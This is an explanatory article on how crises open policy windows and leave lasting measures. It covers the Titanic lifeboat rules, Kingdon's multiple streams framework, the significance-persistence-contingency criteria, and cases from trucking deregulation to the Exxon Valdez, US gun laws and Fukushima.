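# Crises as policy windows and the ratchet effect of emergency measures

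## What is claimed about crises and lasting change

Within months of a war, a financial crash or a disaster, governments sometimes adopt measures they had rejected for years, and some of these stay in force long after the emergency ends. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for the short period when a previously blocked proposal has a real chance of adoption. Economists and historians use "ratchet effect" for the tendency of government's size or power to rise in a crisis and fall back only partway afterwards. Campaigners often advise having a plan written before the crisis comes.

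### The Titanic and the lifeboat rules

The sinking of RMS Titanic on 15 April 1912 killed more than 800 passengers and 688 crew, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. The ship was carrying 2,201 people and had lifeboat places for 1,178. The number of lifeboats complied with the British statutes of the time, according to the Library of Congress (2012).

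The Titanic carried more lifeboats than the law required. In 1894 the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for merchant shipping, had issued a table that set the minimum number of boats by a ship's tonnage, not by the number of people aboard. The table's top category was "10,000 and upwards", because the largest emigrant steamer then afloat was 12,952 tons. The Titanic was 46,328 tons. The rules required any emigrant ship of 10,000 tons or more to carry 9,625 cubic feet of boats and rafts, enough for about 962 people.

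The idea of boats for everyone was already old by then. Lord Mersey, who led the British inquiry, traced its history in the report section *Board of Trade's Administration* (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry). In 1886 three of the Board's officers proposed doubling the number of boats that emigrant ships had to carry, and inducing owners to add collapsible boats and rafts until there was room for all. A House of Commons committee went further in 1887 and wanted the law to compel every seagoing passenger ship to carry enough for all on board in moderate weather. The 1894 rules contained no such requirement, and the Board did not change them for eighteen years. Sir Alfred Chalmers, its nautical adviser for most of that time, told the inquiry that this was because the safety record was clean, ships were getting stronger, more boats would need more crew, and owners were voluntarily exceeding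 the required scale. Mersey found much of this persuasive but did not think it justified the delay.

The Board moved quickly after the sinking, and by September 1912 it had published draft rules requiring lifeboats for everyone on board. Hansard's *HC Deb 07 October 1912 vol 42 cc32-148* (1912) records that when the Commons debated the rules on 7 October, members who spoke for the shipowners accused the Board of legislating in panic, and one called boats for all an "absurd fetish". Several wanted no new rules until other countries had agreed to the same ones. The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)* recounts that delegates from 13 countries then met in London and in January 1914 concluded a convention requiring lifeboats and lifejackets for all passengers and crew.

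The Board of Trade had begun to revise its lifeboat table in February 1911, after questions in Parliament and more than a year before the Titanic sank. Its principal ship surveyor drafted a scale that would have given a ship of the Titanic's size enough lifeboat places for everyone who was aboard when it sank, though with a large reduction for ships with efficient watertight compartments. In July 1911 the Board's advisory committee, which included shipowners, crews, underwriters and shipbuilders, proposed a much weaker scale. Under its proposal, according to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Report of Life-Saving Appliances Subcommittee*, a ship with wireless and good watertight compartments could have sailed legally with lifeboat places for 830, fewer than the Titanic actually had. The Board asked for a more thorough revision in a letter that it sent the day after the sinking but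 had started to prepare some days before. Britain would therefore probably have had new lifeboat rules without the disaster, but it is much less clear whether they would have provided for everyone aboard.

Only five of the 13 countries ratified the 1914 treaty, and Britain, ratifying in December 1914, reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war was over. According to *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, published by IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, the war prevented the treaty from coming into force. But successor treaties followed in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974. The 1974 version, with its many amendments, is still in force and includes a chapter on lifeboats and other life-saving appliances, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*.

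### Three claims, and who makes them

Anyone who cites the Titanic as proof that crises bring lasting change is making three claims: that a crisis makes change possible, that ideas people prepared earlier determine what the change contains, and that the change outlasts the crisis. Each claim has its own literature, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The political scientist John Kingdon is the usual source for the claim that crises make change possible. His study of the US federal government, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), introduced the policy window, a brief chance to bring together a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count more than 30,000 citations of Kingdon's book. A focusing event can open a window. Such an event is sudden, rare and harmful,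 and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. The sinking of the Titanic is a clear example. Kingdon sought to explain how issues reach the point of decision, though, and his theory does little to explain whether the resulting measures last for decades.

The best-known statement of the claim about content is in the economist Milton Friedman's preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*. Economic Sociology's *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reprints the passage. Friedman wrote that people's actions in a crisis "depend on the ideas that are lying around", and that the job of thinkers like him was to keep alternatives alive until the moment came. In the same passage, Friedman also makes a stronger claim about possibility than Kingdon does: "Only a crisis — actual or perceived — produces real change." A single counterexample would refute that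 sentence, but not his point about ideas.

The standard reference on how emergency measures outlast crises is *Crisis and Leviathan* (Higgs, 2012; first published in 1987), by the economist and historian Robert Higgs. Higgs argued that the world wars and the Great Depression each left the US government with more power than it had before, even after officials had dismantled much of the emergency machinery. He regards this as a loss of liberty. People who hope that a disaster will bring permanent safety rules are counting on a similar effect, but they would welcome it.

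The ratchet effect is a claim about government as a whole, so it can hold even when particular measures end. Higgs gives the example of the War Finance Corporation of the First World War, which did not last but set a precedent as the model for the Reconstruction Finance Corporation of the Depression.

Each of these claims can hold without the others. In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) report Kingdon's view that many windows open but most close before anyone has used them, so a crisis can make change possible without producing any. Prepared ideas can be adopted without a disaster if the government changes, and Zahariadis's work on privatisation in Britain starts from a new government that did not want to invest in nationalised industries. A measure that officials improvise in a week may last for decades if enough people come to depend on it, and one that experts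 spent years refining can be dropped after the next election. Nor does a crisis always create an opening. By Higgs's account, President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief for the unemployed and held to the gold standard in the depression of 1893 to 1896 because the prevailing ideology was against a larger federal role.

The lifeboat case fits poorly with a simple reading of Friedman. Two ideas were lying around in April 1912: the old principle of room for everyone, and the advisory committee's recent and much milder scale. The milder one was further along in the official process, but it had little chance after the sinking, and in July 1912 the advisory committee itself accepted that there should be boats or rafts for all. Having a proposal ready evidently matters, but in this case the disaster also had a large effect on which of the ready proposals prevailed.

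### Windows that matter for a long time

Historians and political scientists call some of these periods critical junctures, a stronger term than policy window. A critical juncture is a short period in which choices are unusually open and have long effects. The openness resembles a policy window, but nobody can observe the long effects at the time. Most windows are not critical junctures, since a government can use one to pass a measure that its successor easily repeals.

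The effects usually last because of path dependence, in which early choices make it harder to change course later. In a letter of 16 April 1912, for example, the Board of Trade saw no reason why a new ship could not have more than eight pairs of davits (the cranes that lower the boats) on each side, provided that the designers knew the rule before they drew the plans. For ships already afloat, the same rule could mean structural alterations and heavy expense. Shipbuilders had built to a lax table for eighteen years, and the resulting fleet had become a reason not to tighten it. Once designers work to a stricter rule, path dependence protects that rule in much the same way.

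The philosopher William MacAskill applies this thinking to the very long run in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes until it cools, and holds that institutions and values often show "early plasticity, later rigidity". Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, calls this one of three contentious claims that the argument depends on. MacAskill's criteria for judging a change are useful even to a reader who doubts the history.

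### Significance, persistence and contingency

There are three criteria. Significance is how much better or worse the world is, per year, while a state of affairs lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how much it depended on the event or action in question, rather than happening anyway.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, turn these into definitions. Let T be the total time for which the state of affairs exists, given the event. Let ΔT be the part of that time which the event added, and ΔV the value which the event added. Then:

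- significance = ΔV / ΔT
- persistence = T
- contingency = ΔT / T

The product of the three is ΔV, the difference the event made, because everything else cancels. Contingency is 1 if the state of affairs would never have existed without the event and 0 if it would have existed for just as long anyway.

Suppose a disaster leads a government to adopt a safety rule that lasts 100 years, and that without the disaster the government would have adopted the same rule ten years later and dropped it on the same date. The rule's persistence is 100 years, but its contingency is only 0.1, because the disaster accounts for only ten of those years. Persistence times contingency equals ΔT, the counterfactual persistence, which is how long adopting a policy makes the world different from what it would otherwise have been. This can be close to zero even for a law that lasts a century, if the law would soon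 have been adopted anyway.

(The definitions work best when an event changes how long something exists. If the alternative to a strong rule was a weak rule over the same hundred years, then a lifeboat rule of some kind exists either way, ΔT is zero and the first formula has no answer. MacAskill and colleagues give a second version for such cases, in which contingency is the share of the total value that depends on the event. If the weak rule is worth half as much as the strong one, that share is one half. The Titanic may well be a case of this kind.)

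A crisis can help pass a significant measure that ordinary bargaining would have weakened, as the advisory committee weakened the lifeboat scale in 1911. But lawmakers may focus on the most visible feature of the last disaster and pass a rule that answers public anger while leaving much of the danger in place. One shipowner in the 1912 debate noted that the crew had launched the last boat only fifteen minutes before the ship sank, and doubted that more boats would have saved anyone. The inquiry had blamed excessive speed, and the draft rules did nothing about speed. Shipowners had their own reasons to prefer this argument, but it has some merit.

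Whether a crisis measure lasts depends on what happens after attention moves elsewhere. Repeal is harder if the crisis has left behind an inspectorate, a treaty or an industry that has already paid to comply. A rule that people supported only because they were alarmed is easier to repeal. The next crisis may also push aside the response to the last one, as the First World War pushed aside the 1914 convention.

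A crisis's importance is most likely to be overestimated when judging contingency, or how much a change depended on the crisis. A measure that officials had blocked for decades, with no sign of movement, looks highly contingent on the disaster that released it. If a revision was already under way, or if similar disasters were likely to follow, the disaster may only have brought the date forward. For someone deciding whether to spend years preparing a proposal, the relevant question is how much the change would depend on that preparation, not on the disaster. Friedman hoped for the moment when the politically impossible becomes "politically inevitable", but if a measure is inevitable by then, one more advocate adds very little, except perhaps by changing its details.

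### From event to lasting measure

Together, the claims describe a sequence in which an event happens, it gets attention, a suitable proposal is available, a government adopts it, and the measure survives. If any step fails, no lasting measure results. If each of the four steps after the event succeeded half the time, only one event in sixteen would lead to a lasting measure, and a collection of famous successes would leave out the other fifteen.

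The steps are not independent, so that arithmetic is not an estimate. Cairney and Zahariadis take from Kingdon the point that attention to a problem may rise and last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. The order of the steps is also slightly misleading. The available proposal comes third, but somebody usually has to write it before the event, because attention moves on faster than anyone can work out a major reform. The Commons committee's call for lifeboats for everyone on board had been in print for twenty-five years when the Titanic sank.

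## How a policy window opens and closes

A proposal can sit unused for decades and then pass within months. Kingdon's explanation for this starts from a study of universities, *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which called them "organized anarchies". Their members disagree about what they want, only partly understand how the organisation works, and take part in decisions only when they have time. Members often have a solution before they have a problem, and the paper describes a computer as "an answer actively looking for a question". This happens because people who have built something, or believe in it, want to see it used.

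### The garbage can model

The garbage can of the title is an occasion for a decision, such as hiring someone or signing a contract. People throw in whatever problems and solutions they have at hand, and the outcome depends on what is in the can, and who is around, when the decision has to be made. Cohen and colleagues therefore treated problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice as separate streams, each with its own timing.

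They explored the idea in a computer simulation with ten decisions, ten decision-makers and twenty problems over twenty periods. In each period, every decision-maker works on whichever available decision is closest to completion, and every problem attaches to a decision by the same rule. The organisation makes a decision once the effort spent on it matches the effort that the attached problems require. Together the decision-makers supply 5.5 units of effort per period, of which 60 per cent is effective, giving 66 effective units over the whole run. Solving all twenty problems takes 22 units in the lightest version and 66 in the heaviest, so in principle there is always enough effort to solve them all.

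Across 324 versions of the simulation, the organisation made all but one of its ten decisions on average, but left 12.3 of the twenty problems unsolved. About 40 per cent of decisions resolved problems. The organisation made the rest either before any problem was attached to them or after the problems had moved to another decision. The simulation shows that an organisation can make most of its decisions and still leave most of its problems unsolved without anyone acting in bad faith. It doesn't prove anything about real governments, because Cohen and colleagues chose the rules.

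Kingdon adapted the garbage can model to the US federal government, drawing on some 240 interviews, mainly about health and transport. He kept the idea of separate streams, each with "a life of its own", according to a passage reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. He reduced them to three: problems, proposals and politics. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) says that the politics stream absorbed the participants and the occasions for choice. Political scientists call the result the multiple streams framework.

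### The three streams

A condition becomes a problem when people in or near government come to think that they should do something about it. They notice conditions in three ways. An indicator changes, as when a housing affordability index worsens. A focusing event, such as a disaster, forces the matter on them. Or they get feedback on an existing programme, from a formal evaluation or from the officials who run it, and learn that it is not working. (Researchers are not strict about the second of these. Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *From policy theory to application*, include Knut, a polar bear born in Berlin Zoo whom campaigners made a symbol of global warming, which is some way from a shipwreck.)

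People have to interpret even an event as stark as a shipwreck. They could treat the loss of the Titanic as a problem with lifeboats or with speed. Some recent work uses the term "problem broker" for a person who persuades policymakers to see a condition as a particular kind of problem, whether or not that person has a solution to offer.

Proposals develop elsewhere and much more slowly. Kingdon described a community of specialists, including civil servants, congressional staff, academics and analysts for interest groups, who try out ideas on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings. He compared their ideas to molecules in the "primeval soup" before life began, because they collide, combine and mostly disappear. Advocates float a proposal, see how people react, amend it and float it again. Over the years, the specialists and politicians who once thought it outlandish get used to it,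 a process Kingdon called "softening up".

The proposals that survive are technically feasible, fit the values of the people who will judge them, and have tolerable costs. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım (2022), in *Institutions in the politics of policy change*, add from Kingdon's account that the public must be likely to tolerate the proposal and politicians must be receptive to it. Herweg and colleagues consider the policy stream ready once at least one proposal meets the criteria. These criteria may not apply everywhere, though. Cairney and Jones (2016), in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*, cite a study of China in which a proposal's technical infeasibility helped bring about change, almost the opposite of what Kingdon's account would suggest.

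The politics stream consists of the public mood, organised interests, and the people who hold office. Politicians respond to the mood as they perceive it, and a study of Germany's labour market reforms of the early 2000s found that key figures had misjudged it. Parties matter more in parliamentary systems than in the United States, which Kingdon studied, and party policy experts may belong to the community of specialists. Interest groups rarely create an opening on their own because they mostly work to block or amend proposals already under discussion.

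According to Herweg and colleagues, the politics can be favourable enough at this stage before a majority exists, but some minister or influential legislator must be willing to try to build one.

### Coupling and the policy entrepreneur

Even when all three streams are ready, somebody has to join the problem, the proposal and the political opportunity into one case for action, which Kingdon called coupling. Policy entrepreneurs do this, investing their own time, money and reputation, and they may work inside or outside government. Ken Livingstone, as Mayor of London, promoted the city's congestion charge and tied his re-election to its success.

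Kingdon thought that policy entrepreneurs benefited from persistence, good political connections, negotiating skill and some claim to a hearing (expertise, office, or the ability to speak for others). Most of their work is giving talks, writing position papers, drafting bills and having lunch with people, usually for years and often with no result. He also thought their power was limited, and compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who can be ready for it and ride it well but cannot make it come.

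Coupling is the least understood part of the theory, and Herweg and colleagues concede that most studies treat it as a black box. They cite a Canadian case in which Alberta's schools adopted daily physical activity while proposals to get children walking to school got no support. The proposed explanation is that a physician who believed in exercise became Minister of Learning and used the powers of the office. That may well be right, but it relies on one person's beliefs and position, so it would be hard to compare with explanations of other cases that rely on different individuals.

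### What opens a window

A window can open in the problem stream or in the politics stream. A problem window opens when an indicator worsens, a programme visibly fails or a focusing event occurs, and policymakers think the problem is important enough to act on. Herweg and colleagues suggest that policymakers are most likely to think so when the problem threatens their re-election. Gerhard Schröder's government in Germany had promised to cut unemployment to a specific figure, but took up the issue only half a year before the next election was due.

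A political window opens when the government or legislature changes, or when the public mood shifts. A newly elected government often already has proposals and looks for problems to justify them, whereas officials responding to a disaster start with a problem and look for a proposal to address it.

Problem windows are mostly unpredictable, while political windows are often predictable because elections and budgets follow a calendar. There are exceptions in both cases, since a scheduled report can reveal a problem and a government can fall without warning. When the date of a window is known, people preparing a proposal can plan for it.

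Predictable windows may also be far more common than random ones. Cairney and Jones report that Michael Howlett's 1998 quantitative study of Canada found far more windows after regular events, such as elections, than random windows. This result concerns how often windows open, and the rarer ones could still matter more when they do. But a campaigner who waits for a catastrophe and ignores the electoral calendar is probably missing most of the chances to change policy.

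### What closes it

The Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, following Kingdon, gives several reasons why a window closes:

- People believe that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have.
- They conclude that the effort is going nowhere and stop putting time into it.
- The crisis passes, and with it the reason for hurry.
- A key person leaves office or changes job.
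- No single proposal emerges that enough people can support.

People who write proposals have the most control over the last of these. The first can defeat advocates who seem to be winning, because a weak measure may relieve the pressure to act as effectively as a strong one. If the Board of Trade had adopted its committee's mild lifeboat scale in the summer of 1911, it could have sincerely told Parliament that it had dealt with the lifeboat issue.

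Several of these processes can run at once and reinforce each other. As a crisis fades, a minister has less reason to spend time on a difficult bill, and supporters who see the minister losing interest start to give up too. That leaves no time for softening up, which has to come before the window opens.

### From the agenda to a decision

Kingdon set out to explain agendas, the lists of subjects that officials are paying serious attention to. A 2023 chapter by Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, quoted in Zohlnhöfer and Herweg's *Alive and Kicking at 40*, puts the core of his theory in testable form: an agenda becomes more likely to change if a policy window opens, the streams are ready for coupling, and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change.

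The hypothesis is about likelihood, so a single counterexample does not refute it. A researcher could test it by comparing windows in which every stream was ready and someone was pushing for change with windows in which at least one of these conditions was missing, and checking whether the agenda changed more often in the first group.

The hypothesis also does not cover whether proposals are adopted, and many fail after reaching the agenda. Lifeboats had been on the Board of Trade's agenda for over a year when the Titanic sank, but the Board had adopted no new rules.

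Herweg, Christian Huß and Zohlnhöfer extended the theory in 2015 to cover this gap. They distinguish an agenda window, in which a proposal gets serious attention, from a decision window, in which it needs a majority. The central figure in the decision window is a political entrepreneur, an elected official or minister who has been persuaded to support the proposal but may have had no part in devising it. The entrepreneur tries to win votes by offering concessions, bundling the proposal with other measures, or finding a way around anyone who can veto it.

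The extension gives formal institutions a role that they lacked in Kingdon's account. The number of people who can veto a bill has a large effect on whether it passes, but little effect on whether its topic becomes urgent. The extension also explains why the policy adopted often differs from the one the policy entrepreneur proposed. In a 2024 revision, which Signé summarises, Øvald goes further and argues that the agenda window usually produces only a commitment to act. On that view, much of the policy's content is still undecided when the bargaining starts, and advocates who stop work after the minister's announcement miss the chance to influence it.

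### A worked case: trucking in the United States

Kingdon's own research covered transport deregulation, and trucking went through each of these steps. From 1935 a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, controlled which firms could carry which goods on which interstate routes, and hauliers set many of their rates jointly. By the 1970s economists had been arguing for years that the system kept prices high. Their proposal to let more firms compete did well on Kingdon's tests because it was technically simple, cost the Treasury little, and appealed both to conservatives who disliked regulation and to liberals who disliked cartels.

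The problem was inflation and the price of fuel. When fuel prices rose sharply in the mid-1970s, farmers, manufacturers and other businesses that shipped by truck joined liberal consumer groups in a coalition for deregulation, as Mucciaroni recounts in *The garbage can model and the study of the policy-making process*. Trucking companies and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, benefited from the closed market and fought to keep it. Deregulation reached the agenda, and President Gerald Ford sent Congress a trucking bill in 1975, but Congress did not pass it.

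Senator Edward Kennedy was the most prominent policy entrepreneur, and he began with airlines. His 1975 hearings drew attention to how regulation affected fares, and Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Kingdon used the word "spillover" for the way success in one field can make a window more likely in a neighbouring one. Advocates have a precedent to cite and some of the same allies. Jimmy Carter's election in 1976 had put another supporter of deregulation in the White House. In 1979 Carter and Kennedy backed a trucking bill, which became the Motor Carrier Act of 1980.

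The decision stage shaped the contents of the act, which made it much easier for new firms to enter the market but kept the commission and let hauliers go on setting some rates together. A worsening indicator, a change of president and a precedent from the airlines were enough to open this window over about five years, without a disaster.

### How researchers use the theory

Case studies that apply Kingdon's theory are easy to write, and there are hundreds of them. *A River Runs Through It* (2016), a review by Michael Jones and colleagues, examined 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited the theory. It classed 311 as applying the theory and the rest as mentioning it in passing. The 311 covered 65 countries, and 88 per cent were qualitative. About a third discussed all five of the theory's main elements (the three streams, the window and the entrepreneur), and only 39 stated clear hypotheses.

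Cairney and Jones read 41 studies closely, most of them from a list that a leading scholar of the framework had picked to show it at its best. Three studies tested hypotheses, or something like them, and each examined something different. Fifteen adapted the framework to a new setting, such as the European Union or a local government. Cairney and Jones attribute both the framework's popularity and the weakness of research using it to a low "barrier to entry", since a researcher can read one book, or just a couple of its chapters, and produce a publishable case study.

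The literature on the theory has kept growing. DeLeo and colleagues found 3,459 articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022. Of these, 334 applied the theory, including 59 in 2022.

### Is it more than a metaphor?

Critics have long complained that the framework's figures of speech, such as streams, windows and soup, give political events new names without explaining them. Critics had already said the same of the garbage can model. Mucciaroni makes the complaint more exact by asking whether anyone could describe an item that reached the agenda although no one in government thought it a problem, or although the politics were against it. If a problem is whatever decision-makers treat as one, and favourable politics are whatever the people in power allowed, then no such case can exist, and the theory is true by definition.

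The risk is greatest when researchers start from a law that passed and look backwards. They will always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable moment, because a law could hardly have passed without them. Researchers can reduce this risk by defining in advance what counts as a ready stream and by also studying windows that closed without a law. Zahariadis did this in a study of British Rail, which covered six windows between 1974 and 1992, before privatisation in 1993. He found that the entrepreneurs' position and strategy explained much of the difference in outcomes. Herweg and colleagues praise the study and add that few others have looked at failures.

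DeLeo and colleagues wrote *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* largely as an answer to these charges. It is a manual, with shared hypotheses, advice on measuring each element, and model studies to follow. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg argue that some of the old criticism no longer holds, because anyone who now uses the framework loosely has better tools available. They also mention promising quantitative tests of individual parts. That seems a fair reply to the charge that nobody can test the theory, but there are still too few tests to tell whether the theory is right. Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, expects the call for rigour to appeal to a small core of specialists but not to reach the many scholars who only borrow the framework's vocabulary.

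A second dispute is over whether the streams are independent. Mucciaroni thinks Kingdon made them far too separate, and the trucking case supports his view. Higher fuel prices were a problem, but they also changed the politics by giving shippers a reason to organise. Experts consider what politicians will accept when they design proposals, and past policies create new problems. For example, the generous tax loopholes that Congress created in 1981 lost so much revenue that by the mid-1980s some members of both parties wanted to close them. Robinson and Eller (2010) surveyed people involved in preventing violence in Texas schools and found that the same people worked on both problems and solutions.

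Kingdon did allow for some links between the streams, and Cohen and colleagues had described theirs as "not completely independent" from the start. Independence is a simplifying assumption, and its usefulness depends on the case. The Texas result shows that some people take part in more than one stream, but the streams can still move at different speeds. A good part of the assumption looks safe for sudden disasters, because their timing does not depend on whether a policy proposal is ready. The assumption is much weaker for slow problems such as inflation, where advocates have years to shape how the public understands the problem and who organises around it.

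Mucciaroni's other objection, which is harder to meet, is that the framework explains when an issue reaches the agenda better than it explains why some issues never do. For decades, neither poverty nor discrimination against gay people was on the US agenda, because most people assumed that nothing could be done about poverty and that the discrimination was justified. No indicator or focusing event would have opened a window while those beliefs held. Bolukbasi and Yıldırım try to fix this by adding institutions to each part of the framework, and they count informal rules and inherited definitions of a problem as institutions. The additions make the framework more realistic but remove some of the simplicity that made it popular.

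### Punctuated equilibrium

The main alternative account of sudden policy change is punctuated equilibrium, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). The theory is meant to explain why most policies barely change for long periods and a few then change enormously. Like Kingdon, Baumgartner and Jones start from the fact that governments can attend to only a few issues at a time. Each of the others is left to a small group of officials, legislators and interests who share an understanding of the issue and control access to it. Baumgartner and Jones call this a policy monopoly. It lasts until outsiders redefine the issue and bring it before people who are not committed to the existing policy.

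Their followers have better data than Kingdon's. Using a common codebook and database, they found that public budgets in the United States and seven other countries follow the same basic pattern of many small changes and a few huge ones.

The two theories are mostly compatible, and Cairney and Jones treat them as different ways to read the same events. The theories differ on how much preparation a large change needs. For Kingdon, a radical proposal normally needs years of softening up before it can benefit from a window. Baumgartner and Jones think a new venue may accept it with far less preparation, because nobody there has a stake in the old policy. An advocate who followed Kingdon would spend the years before a window opens persuading specialists, while one who followed Baumgartner and Jones would also look for a different committee, court or level of government to take the proposal to.

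## How often disasters change policy

Famous cases can show how a disaster leads to a new policy, but because of selection bias they cannot show how often that happens. Lists of disasters that changed the law include the Titanic because Britain changed its lifeboat rules after it sank. They leave out the wrecks after which governments did nothing, which few people now remember.

To estimate how often disasters change policy, a historian has to count the disasters that led to nothing as well as those that led to laws. If a disaster came shortly before each of twenty landmark safety laws, disasters might nearly always lead to laws, or there might have been 400 comparable disasters, 380 of which led to nothing. The historian also needs to know how often governments passed similar laws in years without disasters, because a country that tightens its rules every few years will sometimes do so just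 after a disaster by coincidence.

In *From crisis to reform*, Boin and 't Hart (2022) call the belief that crises bring renewal the "crisis-reform thesis". They find it in most leading theories of policymaking, including those of Kingdon and of Baumgartner and Jones, but report that empirical research does not confirm it. They interpret that research as showing that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for policy change, though it can be an important precursor.

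The term "focusing event" can also leave failures out of the count. If it means an event that focused attention on a problem, every focusing event succeeded by definition. In 1997 the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a *potential* focusing event only by features that an observer can check at the time. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, a recent book by Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, including Birkland, uses this definition and adds that nobody can know in advance whether such an event will have a substantial effect on the agenda. A fair count has to start from all potential events, including those that had no effect.

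### Birkland's four kinds of disaster

In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared how American policymakers responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured news attention by coverage in the *New York Times* and congressional attention by testimony at hearings. He also recorded what the witnesses talked about, so he could tell whether a disaster had led anyone at the hearings to propose a way to prevent the next one or had only led Congress to hold more hearings.

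According to a review of Birkland's book on the MIT OpenCourseWare site, Congress mainly discussed mitigation after earthquakes, meaning steps taken beforehand to reduce the damage, such as stricter building codes, whereas after hurricanes it mainly discussed relief for the victims. Birkland attributes the difference to the earthquake field's broad and cohesive coalition of advocates. Seismologists and engineers had helped persuade Congress to set up a national earthquake programme in 1977, and they could make their case again after each new earthquake. No comparable group lobbied Congress for stronger houses after each hurricane.

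These advocates did not need much public support. In the later book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland notes that professionals know about the earthquake threat outside California, such as around Memphis, while the public is much less aware of it. But hurricanes and earthquakes also differ in ways unrelated to advocacy. An earthquake gives almost no warning, while a hurricane usually gives days, so forecasting and evacuation compete with building codes as remedies. With only four kinds of disaster to compare, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the advocates.

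Oil spills and nuclear accidents are also different because there is usually someone to blame. Environmental groups could use a large spill against an industry that had few defenders while oil was washing ashore. Nuclear power already had well-organised supporters as well as opponents, and the two sides drew different lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An organised community therefore does most to change policy when it broadly agrees on a remedy, and two organised communities that want opposite things can leave policy roughly where it was.

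### The Exxon Valdez

The Exxon Valdez spill is the standard example of a successful focusing event among oil spills. The tanker struck a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to agree on a single law about who pays for spills. The main obstacle was that the House of Representatives tended to want federal law to override stricter state laws, which the Senate opposed.

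Seventeen months after the spill, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. No member of either chamber had voted against the final version. The act required new tankers to have double hulls, phased out single-hulled ones by 2015, raised the limits on shipowners' liability, and left the states free to go further. It also authorised the first spending from a clean-up fund that Congress had created in 1986.

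In December 1976 the tanker Argo Merchant ran aground off Nantucket, Massachusetts, and spilled more than seven million gallons of oil. Congress tightened its tanker safety rules in 1978 but still could not agree on liability. Several differences may explain why the outcome changed after the 1989 Alaskan spill. That spill was larger, it reached the shore, and television showed oil-covered seabirds and otters for weeks. More spills followed in American waters, including three within about a day in June 1989, and these probably helped keep attention on the issue through seventeen months of bargaining. Two cases are too few to determine which of these reasons mattered most.

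### Mass shootings and American gun laws

Mass shootings allow a better test because there have been many of them, in different states, and the killers do not time them around the legislative calendar. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, is the main study. It covers shootings and gun legislation in all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, including more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws. The researchers sorted the laws by whether they loosened or tightened restrictions.

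The researchers then compared the change in a state's legislation after a mass shooting with the change in other states over the same period. This removes national trends, such as rising interest in gun policy. It may also understate the effect of the most notorious shootings, because these can influence legislators in the comparison states too.

In the year after a mass shooting in a state, legislators there introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, and the increase was larger when the shooting got more media coverage. This is a strong response given that mass shootings account for less than 1 per cent of American gun deaths.

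Enacted laws followed a different pattern. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a mass shooting led to significantly more laws that loosened gun restrictions. The increase was 75 per cent in the paper's 2016 working version. Democratic legislatures passed some strict laws after shootings, but the researchers found no significant effect on the number of laws they enacted.

The Republican response makes sense to people who believe that an armed teacher or passer-by could have stopped the killer, and who therefore see a shooting as a reason to let people carry guns in more places. After a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Senator Ted Cruz argued that more gun control would not have prevented the attack. Poliquin also pointed out that none of the 30 states with a Republican-controlled legislature had banned assault weapons, although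 national polls showed majority support for a ban.

This is the clearest evidence that a shock can move policy in either direction. A shooting gave legislators a reason to act on guns, and those in the majority used it to pass laws they already wanted. Judging by the laws enacted up to 2014, mass shootings on balance set back gun control, although counting only new bills would have suggested the opposite.

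The pattern may have changed since then. Congress passed a modest gun law a month after the Uvalde shooting, with the votes of fifteen Republican senators. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that because supporters of gun control are better organised, well-informed advocates should be ready with specific policies whenever the issue returns to the news. Opponents have organised too, and more than 400 cities and towns have passed resolutions against enforcing new gun restrictions.

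### One accident, many governments

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three of them melted down. Every government with nuclear power stations learned of the accident at the same time and had much the same information, but their responses varied widely.

Germany went furthest. Within four days Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the seven oldest reactors would shut down for three months. At the end of June parliament voted by a large majority to close every German reactor by the end of 2022. The last three stopped in April 2023, delayed briefly by the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Swiss government decided not to replace its reactors at the end of their lives, and Italians voted in a referendum against a return to nuclear power.

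After the Fukushima accident in 2011, France, Britain and the United States reviewed the safety of their nuclear plants and kept them. In February 2012 American regulators approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since the 1970s. China paused approvals of new plants, then resumed them. Japan shut down all its reactors and set up a new nuclear regulator, but began restarting reactors in 2015.

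Whatever the Fukushima accident revealed about German reactors also applied to French ones, but the two countries' politics differed. Germany had a strong Green party and a large anti-nuclear movement, which Chernobyl had strengthened. Baden-Württemberg was due to hold an important state election on 27 March 2011, and the Greens went on to lead the new state government.

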